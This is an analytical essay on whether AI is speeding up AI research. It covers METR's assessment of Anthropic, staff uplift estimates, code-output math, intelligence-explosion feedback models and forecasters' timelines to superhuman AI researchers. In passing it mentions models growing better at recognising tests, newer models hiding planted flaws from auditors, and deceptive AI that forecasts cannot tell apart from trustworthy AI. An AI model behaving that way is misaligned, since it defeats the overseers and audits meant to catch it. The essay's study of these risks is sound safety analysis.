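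METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025. Hiring is one candidate. dprkay counted eleven researchers quoted in METR's report. One named hiring as the biggest factor, another named it as one of the two biggest, and a third favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by another pseudonymous writer, offers the most interesting rival explanation, which is that Anthropic's recent speedup might come from the same advance that sped up OpenAI a year earlier. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024 because of OpenAI's new reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled, so each company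 has sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speedup, because agents were not good enough at the time.

This fits the public scores well and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. However, Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

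The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the speedup came from reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute, progress should slow when that share stops growing. dprkay suspects the share is already so large that it may not be able to double again. If the speedup came from AI assistance, the pace should hold or rise as the assistants improve, and other companies with good agents should speed up too.

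Pretraining loss could help separate them sooner. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, so it would not reflect a speedup that came only from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* a month after METR's assessment, in response to OpenAI publishing its own. Loss alone would not settle the question, since a company can also lower it by using more compute.

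The findings METR could report suggest that AI mostly speeds up people and does not yet replace them. AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't evaluate that finding because the details of the bottlenecks are redacted.

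### Staff estimates of their own speedup

Before METR's assessment, much of the evidence came from asking employees. According to a passage in *wunan's shortform*, an earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) reported that heavy users of AI put their own uplift at a median of 2 and a mean of more than 3. The passage's writer suspected these numbers were inflated. Anthropic later gave a figure of 4 for Mythos Preview. Cotra reports that by November 2026, staff were informally claiming about 12 from internal models.

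According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic valued its current AI tools as much as technical staff who, without AI, did everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings. The article considers it very unlikely that the tools were that valuable.

An experiment METR ran in early 2025 shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their work. Experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools were much weaker then and some of the developers had little practice with them, so the result does not suggest that AI slows researchers down now.

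People have to guess how much AI speeds up their work, because they rarely do the same task both with and without it. They may notice the part that went quickly and forget the rest of the job. If AI makes someone ten times as fast at half their work and no faster at the other half, they get 1.8 times as much done overall.

Another reason is that people take on tasks they would never have done by hand. Suppose an agent spends an hour building a tool that would have taken a researcher ten hours, but the tool is worth only two hours of the researcher's time. Without AI the researcher would have skipped it, so the real gain is twofold rather than the apparent tenfold.

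Survey design can add to these errors. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research in May and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and wording. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the results provided little evidence about the risk, and that the report overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

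METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a major field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes how much the report depended on other evidence that was not public, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

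Self-reported uplift rose from 2 to 12 in about a year, which probably reflects a real change even if every number is too high. But the 12 is an informal figure, and the earlier figures may have come from different people answering different questions.

### Eight times as much code

Code output is a convenient measure because a company can count it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

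Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for a researcher's useful output. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the value of their work depends equally on code and on everything else:

value = √(code × everything else)

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, value rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa argues that faster coding would still speed up research even if code is useless without ideas to test, because researchers would move their time to other work. In Kwa's model, if code and other work complement each other fairly strongly, researchers would cut coding to about 17% of their time. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made them about 23 times as fast at it, and the uplift would be about 2.7. If code can easily substitute for other work, they would spend most of their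 time coding, AI would only have to make them about five times as fast, and the uplift would be about 2.9. The two uplifts are close because the eightfold figure already reflects how people chose to spend their time.

The calculation is much more sensitive to how much each line of code is worth. AI often writes more code for the same job. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 applies to Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for this extra length is about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to 2.1. One colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. Under those assumptions, the amount of useful code rises less than threefold and the uplift is about 1.6.

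Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. AI models probably didn't become three times as wordy in six months. But they may have led people to produce much more code that nobody needs. Some of the extra code also goes into products such as Claude Code, which may help sales more than research.

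Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. This estimate is more careful than those from the staff surveys, but it assumes researchers spend their time where it is most useful. One reason to doubt this is that many people find writing code with agents fun, so they may do it even when other work would be more useful.

Experiments also need compute, so an uplift of 2.8 for researchers would make research less than 2.8 times as fast. With one plausible weighting of researchers and compute, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. This helps explain how Anthropic could write in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, even while its code output was rising quickly.

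### A model that trained a smaller one

OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model. Like the speedruns in which agents improved the training of tiny models, this is evidence about what an agent can do. Estimating a speedup from it would require knowing how long the job would have taken people, how much people helped the agent, and whether the company needed the smaller model. Training a small model with well-understood methods is also much easier than improving on the last frontier model.

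Spending on agents has a similar limitation, because it measures an input to research rather than the output. dprkay estimates from one of OpenAI's graphs that heavy users among the company's researchers doubled their use of AI in about five weeks, to $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August. OpenAI evidently expects that to be worth the money, but the figure doesn't show how much more research gets done.

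### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more powerful models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating the work rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

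In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version of that August risk report was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

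METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Cotra goes further and reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

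Cotra's reading is reasonable given how Anthropic wrote the rule. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, not that it double the pace by itself, and an 80% share easily meets that standard. It is less certain that the first condition is met, because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also acknowledges that its baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would make progress look more accelerated than it was.

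Waiting until the whole confidence interval lies above two would defeat the purpose of an early warning, because the actual acceleration could be much greater than two by then.

### Measuring progress in alignment too

These results measure capabilities on well-specified tasks, where answers can be scored as right or wrong. METR is uncertain how the scores relate to broader abilities. One reason for caution is that, in the tests of open-ended research, agents did much worse when they had to decide what to measure.

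The assessment does not measure progress in alignment. A model's AECI score could rise by 29 points while the model became better behaved, worse behaved or only better at recognising a test. The assessment also does not measure how much effort Anthropic puts into safety. METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

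Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track how much of their research AI performs, how well people can oversee and stop AI agents' actions, and how they allocate compute. It also provides a first snapshot for Anthropic. The oversight measure is relevant to safety, but the compute measure may not reflect progress on alignment, because a company could double its compute for alignment research and learn very little.

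To find out whether alignment research is speeding up, researchers would need results they could compare from year to year, such as:

- the share of newly planted flaws that auditors find for a fixed cost, without access to the training data;
- how long it takes to get from discovering a fault to a fix that also works on tests nobody optimised for;
- how often a company's safety assessment before release predicted the misbehaviour that people later saw in use;
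- the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch in safety research written by AI;
- how many hours of human work, including checking, go into each alignment result that others manage to reproduce.

Researchers could then compare slopes, as METR did for capabilities. But the models they study keep changing, so finding 15% of the flaws in a 2027 model may take much better methods than finding 15% in a 2026 model, if the newer one is better at hiding them. Testing each year's methods on both the new models and a fixed set of old ones would show whether the methods had improved and how much harder the new models' flaws were to find.

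## From faster research to superintelligence

A company that improves its models twice as fast reaches any given level of ability in half the time. If superintelligence was 10 years away at the old pace, it is now 5 years away, and if it was 40, it is now 20. Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth, so a doubled pace does not by itself make superintelligence near. It would probably be near if the pace kept rising, with each improvement in AI speeding up the research that produces the next. In the subtitle of the November essay on METR's assessment, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

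The mathematician I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Many people now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. According to an informal note from METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. The note suggests asking instead how strong the feedback is and whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

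### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument starts from effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add. Call the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency *a* and that of training compute *c*, so that effective compute used to grow at *a* + *c*. AI has not made training compute grow any faster. To double the total, algorithms have to improve *x* times as fast as before, where:

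*xa* + *c* = 2(*a* + *c*), so *x* = 2 + *c*/*a*

*x* is 2.5 if compute was growing half as fast as algorithmic efficiency, and 3 if the two were growing equally fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

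If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the whole speedup has to come from labour, so the uplift to labour is the square of *x*, a factor of 4 to 9.

Rising difficulty pushes the figure higher. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and each can only be found once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A company that improves its algorithms faster also runs out of such gains sooner.

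Suppose that at the old pace, total research effort had to double every year to keep algorithms improving steadily. At 2.5 times the pace, it has to double about every five months. After three months, the company needs about 30% more effort than its ordinary growth provides. If the extra effort has to come entirely from labour, the company needs about 1.7 times as much labour, which raises the required uplift from 6.25 to between 10 and 11. After six months, the required uplift is nearly 18. Cotra estimates "maybe" 10 and adds that substantially more or less is plausible.

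Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from giving every researcher nine colleagues. Anthropic's staff were informally claiming a similar uplift of 12, though staff estimates of their own speedup have been unreliable.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate of the speedup. METR's best guesses imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast, and the same steps then give an uplift of 4.2 to 5.8 before allowing for rising difficulty. If progress has sped up by a factor of only 1.4, AI accounts for a factor of about 1.3 and the uplift is 2.1 to 2.6, which matches Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output. The result also depends on weighting experiment compute and labour equally. If compute counts for two-thirds and labour for one-third,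 the uplift is the cube of *x*, or 16 to 27 for Cotra's main case.

There is another reason to doubt the higher figures. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that when a company's AI can do as much research alone as its staff could without AI, the two together might achieve about ten times as much as the staff alone. An uplift of 10 would therefore put Anthropic roughly at that point. But according to METR, AI could not yet do the most important work alone. So either the uplift is lower than 10, or AI can speed people up a great deal before it can replace them.

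### Feedback and diminishing returns

A large uplift today does not show that the next one will be larger. Economists usually study whether each uplift will be larger than the last by imagining that AI has taken over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) call an acceleration under these conditions a software intelligence explosion. Holding the number of chips fixed rules out explanations for the acceleration that depend on building factories, which takes years.

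In this setting, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, who then improve the algorithms again. Against this, each improvement is harder to find than the last. The usual measure of which force wins is:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If *r* is above 1, doubling the research inputs more than doubles efficiency. The company's AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, so it also more than doubles, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the workforce less than doubles and progress slows.

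Two hypothetical companies illustrate how much this matters. Both start with the same speedup: automated researchers have cut the time to double algorithmic efficiency from six months to three. From then on, their chips are fixed and each doubling of efficiency doubles their research labour. At the first company, each doubling requires 1.6 times as much research as the one before, so with twice the labour it takes 1.6/2, or 0.8, times as long. At the second company, each doubling requires 2.5 times as much research, so it takes 1.25 times as long as the one before.

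| Doubling of efficiency | Feedback accelerates (*r* ≈ 1.5) | Feedback fades (*r* ≈ 0.76) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second | 2.4 months | 3.8 months |
| Third | 1.9 months | 4.7 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Fifth | 1.2 months | 7.3 months |
| All of the first ten | 13 months | 100 months |

After a year, the first company's algorithms are 128 times as efficient as at the start, and the second company's are eight times as efficient. An outsider who saw only the first three months could not tell the companies apart. By the fifth doubling, the second company is improving its algorithms more slowly than it did before automation. In practice, though, it would also be buying more chips, which had helped it keep up its earlier pace.

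Taken literally, this example has the first company fitting an infinite number of doublings into 15 months, which nobody expects. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that such growth requires the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, to shrink towards zero. A company has to train a model before the model can help build the next one. If training always takes at least a month, progress can still be extremely fast, but the curve never becomes vertical. On training time, Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs. That can delay the limit, but there must be some shortest useful run.

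The efficiency figures also don't show when a company has built a superintelligence. A data centre that runs 128 times as many copies of a good researcher has a much larger workforce, but not a more intelligent one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the workforce could also look for ways to make its successors more intelligent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses several models, including a toy model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if the feedback runs away.

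### Estimates of the feedback's strength

Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models, each with a wide range. The evidence is therefore consistent with both companies in the example.

Tadepalli's own model adds a second condition. Most earlier models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much computing power it needs to do them. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. A company whose AI learns new tasks without becoming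 more efficient spreads the same computing power over more work and gains no extra researchers.

Each condition has its own version of *r*, which must also exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates it at 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

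The estimate of 3.45 may be too high. It is based on METR's time horizons and assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do. But agents failed in open-ended research partly because they judged evidence badly and did not start again, and a longer horizon on scored tasks may not fix that. The estimate of 1.07 may also be too high, because it compares progress only with the growth in staff. Companies were also buying more compute for experiments in those years, and some of the progress must be due to that.

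Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical and estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. One of Naam's supporting arguments, made in September, was that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's assessment six weeks later weakened that argument considerably, but did not address the others, such as the claim that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

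### Davidson's three stages

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages and asks what METR's assessment adds to each:

better AI → more research labour → more research effort → better AI

The update on the first stage is large. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capabilities index in one year, and Davidson would have expected that gain to produce much less extra research labour than METR's findings imply. The update depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the recent speedup, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that conclusion.

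The middle stage depends on whether extra labour is useful without extra compute for experiments. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before, which is hard to explain if compute is the only thing that matters. In the first version of the essay, Davidson wrote that this "rules out" the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. Six days later, Davidson changed the wording to "counts against" the most extreme of those views. The change was justified because Anthropic's compute was still growing throughout the year, and the limit may be above twice the old pace. Davidson has always thought it more plausible that compute would cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and METR's data cannot be used to test that.

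The last stage depends on how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces. METR thinks something other than AI helped in late 2025, so improvements may have been easier to find than people had assumed. Davidson argues that anyone who denies that AI caused the speedup has to find another cause. Unless Anthropic's hiring or its growth in experiment compute also sped up a lot, the remaining explanation is that research effort produces more improvement than expected, which would also strengthen the feedback once AI does the research. This argument is weaker if the speedup came from one new technique, such as large-scale reinforcement learning, because a company can adopt it only once.

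Davidson is confident that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed. If AI already helps more than expected and its help is growing faster than expected, companies have less left to automate and are automating it faster. Davidson updates only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, because that depends on what happens after full automation, which nobody has yet observed at any company. Compute would then be roughly fixed relative to the pace of research, and the easy ideas would be gone.

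Full automation would matter a lot even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimates that it would make AI progress two to three times as fast, and adds "we can't handle that".

### When experiments need more compute

The most serious objection is that AI researchers would run out of computing power to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts it among the strongest objections. Researchers can quickly think of many changes to a training recipe, but they have to run experiments to find out which ones work.

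In the example of the company whose progress accelerated, each doubling of efficiency doubled its labour, and the calculation treated that as doubling its research effort. If experiment compute matters as much as labour and stays fixed, effort rises only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The next doubling of efficiency needs 1.6 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 13% longer, and this change alone turns the acceleration into a slowdown.

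Eth and Davidson answer that with better algorithms, experiments also need less compute. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, research effort doubles after all and progress accelerates as before. The real gain in experiments is probably somewhere between none and double. In this example, progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency lets the company run at least 1.28 times as many experiments on the same chips.

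That sounds achievable for small experiments, which researchers can shrink or stop early. It is less clearly achievable for the experiments that matter most at a leading company, which test whether a change still works on a model close to the largest the company can train. As algorithms improve, the company will want to run those tests on more capable models rather than repeat last year's tests for less money.

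METR's economists list shortages of data, training compute, inference compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration could fizzle out. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a reasonable summary, but several moderate obstacles could together stop the acceleration even if none would do so alone.

### Algorithms that work only at larger scale

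Some improvements barely help small models but help large ones a lot. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parts for each word. In Davidson's invented numbers, the design increases the efficiency of a small training run by a factor of 1.1, and that of a run 100,000 times larger by a factor of four.

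This could make past estimates of *r* too high. Suppose researchers discovered a technique when training runs were small, and companies then increased their compute a thousandfold. Anyone who measured the technique's value today would credit it with gains that depended on the extra compute. During a software intelligence explosion there would be little extra compute, so new techniques would bring smaller gains. Forethought wrote in September that if algorithmic progress were half as fast at constant compute, *r* would also halve, and that this "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

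By late November Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress every few months or every year, and compute doesn't grow a thousandfold in that time. In another invented example, a company trains a 2026 model with three times as much compute as its 2025 model. With the 2025 algorithms, matching the new model would have taken ten times the 2025 model's compute, so the new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 model's scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

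This correction lowers the estimate by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for growth rates. An *r* of 2 would fall to about 1.5, with little effect on the conclusion, but Tadepalli's 1.07 would fall to about 0.8, below the threshold of 1. These numbers are only illustrative, and Tadepalli mostly measures the cost of running models, where the correction may differ. Still, even a small correction matters when the best estimate is so close to 1. Companies could settle much of this by training models with their latest algorithms at last year's scale and publishing the comparison.

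### Skills that scored tasks do not teach

AI learns fastest when it can practise a task repeatedly and get a score each time. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares this to a video game that an AI can play billions of times, trying every combination to see what earns the most points. A company can't have an AI practise negotiating a merger or running a hospital ward this way.

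*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that automated AI research would not quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything, because becoming good at most things requires practice and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise with. In most cases the data does not exist. Simulations would not help much, because automated researchers could not tell whether a model had succeeded at a task they did not yet understand.

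Forethought replies that this confuses a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced networks that mastered both. People show that it is possible to learn a lot from a few examples, so an intelligence explosion inside a data centre could produce a method that learns as much from them as people do. Companies could then collect the data for most jobs in a few months.

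The reply has merit, but it depends on the explosion in AI research happening first. It also can't remove the delay in fields where practice is slow, since even someone who learns perfectly from each clinical trial has to wait for the trial to end. The objection is therefore a reason to expect AI to become superhuman at AI research before it becomes superhuman at virtually everything, and the gap could be months or years.

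AI research may require skills that models don't learn by training on scores. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks this matters less than it seems. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, although there is little evidence that AI can ask profound new questions. Patel argues that mathematicians care about new concepts for their own sake, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a training method produces a better model. Researchers could also have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, about two years earlier by combining ideas that already existed.

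Patel is probably right that a tireless solver of well-defined problems has more to work on in capabilities research than in mathematics. But the agents in Epoch AI's test had a measurable score to improve and still fell far short of a recent human method, though newer models may do much better. Proofs are also easy to check, whereas testing a new training recipe may take a lot of compute, which is in short supply.

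Forethought also considers two problems that arise when AI surpasses the people it learned from. Companies now improve their training data by paying experts to demonstrate their work, but no human will be able to demonstrate work above expert level. AI will also invent techniques that no textbook or forum post explains, and may at first use them less well than the old ones. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping its acceleration, because they make every step harder by roughly the same amount. If every doubling at the accelerating company took 50% longer, the first would take four and a half months instead of three, but each would still take 0.8 times as long as the one before.

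That holds only if the handicap stays constant. If it grew by more than 25% with each doubling, the acceleration would disappear. It might well grow, because each generation of AI would be working on problems further from anything people have written about.

### Where alignment research comes in

None of these forecasting models includes alignment. They measure how capable AI is or how cheaply it works, so a company with deceptive AI would get the same forecast as one with trustworthy AI. Agents' success on scored alignment problems is some evidence for Davidson's first stage, since it shows they can turn computing power into research results, but METR's data from Anthropic is much more direct evidence.

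Alignment research could speed up the loop as well as slow it down. If a weak-to-strong method let companies train agents on work that nobody can score, AI could do more kinds of capabilities research too. In Tadepalli's terms, the method would raise the share of tasks that AI can perform. More honest agents would also need less checking, which could otherwise become one of the human tasks that limit the loop's speed.

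*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the feedback will speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and to society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave less chance to learn from the failures of moderately dangerous ones. An AI workforce that doubles every few months could spend part of its time on alignment. The alignment work that can be scored might then keep up with capabilities, but the work that depends on human judgement would fall behind no matter how many AI researchers were running.

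Safety checks could also set the generation time. Suppose the accelerating company spends six weeks assessing each new model before letting it do research. The fifth doubling would otherwise take about five weeks, so from then on the assessment takes longer than the research. If the company waits for each assessment to finish, efficiency can double at most once every six weeks, and the acceleration ends. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions speed limits and enforced pauses as deliberate restrictions of this kind.

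A company racing its competitors would rather shorten the assessment. It could do that by handing the work to AI agents, but designing tests and weighing their results are among the tasks agents do worst.

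## How forecasters weigh the evidence

Forecasters have to choose dates without knowing how strong this feedback is. Many shortened their forecasts sharply in November 2026, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Results from automated alignment research had very little influence on this change.

### Milestones and time horizons

The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in the course of 2027. The group revises its forecasts every few months. Three of its milestones matter here:

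- **Automated Coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world with no AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A company with an automated coder might still need people to decide what to research, but a company with a SAR would not. TED-AI is a slightly lower bar than superintelligence, which has to exceed the best humans by a wide margin.

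In April 2026 the group's forecasts still depended mostly on METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and had lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would need from three years of human work to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months.

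Opus 4.6 also surprised Cotra. In January, Cotra had expected the best 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, because METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that estimate literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. But the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained.

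### The switch to uplift in August

Time horizons have a basic weakness as a forecasting tool because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. So *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It kept time horizons and company revenue as alternatives.

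Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially (the subtraction makes the quantity zero when AI is no help):

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

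The answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff surveys put coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and, seven months later, at 4. After a correction for Claude Mythos Preview being ahead of trend, this increase implies a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring AC forward to November 2027. But the first survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code, and staff probably overestimate their own uplift. METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought was biased downwards. With a starting uplift of 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, AC would arrive in May 2029.

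The three forecasters also adjusted their models' results using their own judgement. Their final medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070. All three assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

Of the three, only Halstead listed alignment among the things that might change the date. Coding agents already help less than they could because people cannot fully trust them, and Halstead thought the uplift trend might slow if companies became "alignment bottlenecked". If so, good automated alignment research would bring AC closer by making agents more trustworthy. The group's calculations don't include this effect.

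As a cross-check, the group compares events with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres, and that uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was at only 17% of the predicted level. This objection was serious because the scenario's later events all depend on that speedup.

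### The surprise in November

Within weeks, Lifland and colleagues used figures from METR's assessment to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, the estimated chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The speedup was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas uplift had been well behind the scenario's pace in the group's August comparison. Some of that reversal must reflect real progress, but it also shows how little anyone outside the companies had known about uplift.

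All the update's authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Lifland had put the chance of reaching the much easier AC milestone by January 2030 at 50%.

They reached these numbers by trying several methods:

| What the method extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
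| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift as researchers report it | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| How much uplift each extra point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| The full AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that automation will not speed up progress any further, which makes them conservative in one respect. The uplift method is slowest partly because it extends an exponential, while the authors suspect the true curve is steeper. However, it also relies on self-reports that may be too high.

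The fastest forecasts depend mostly on research taste. The AI Futures Model measures taste in standard deviations of human researchers, and under Kokotajlo's settings, AI gains about three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In the median run that matches METR's estimate, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. At double the 2025 pace, it would then need only six months to match a researcher three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best in 740.

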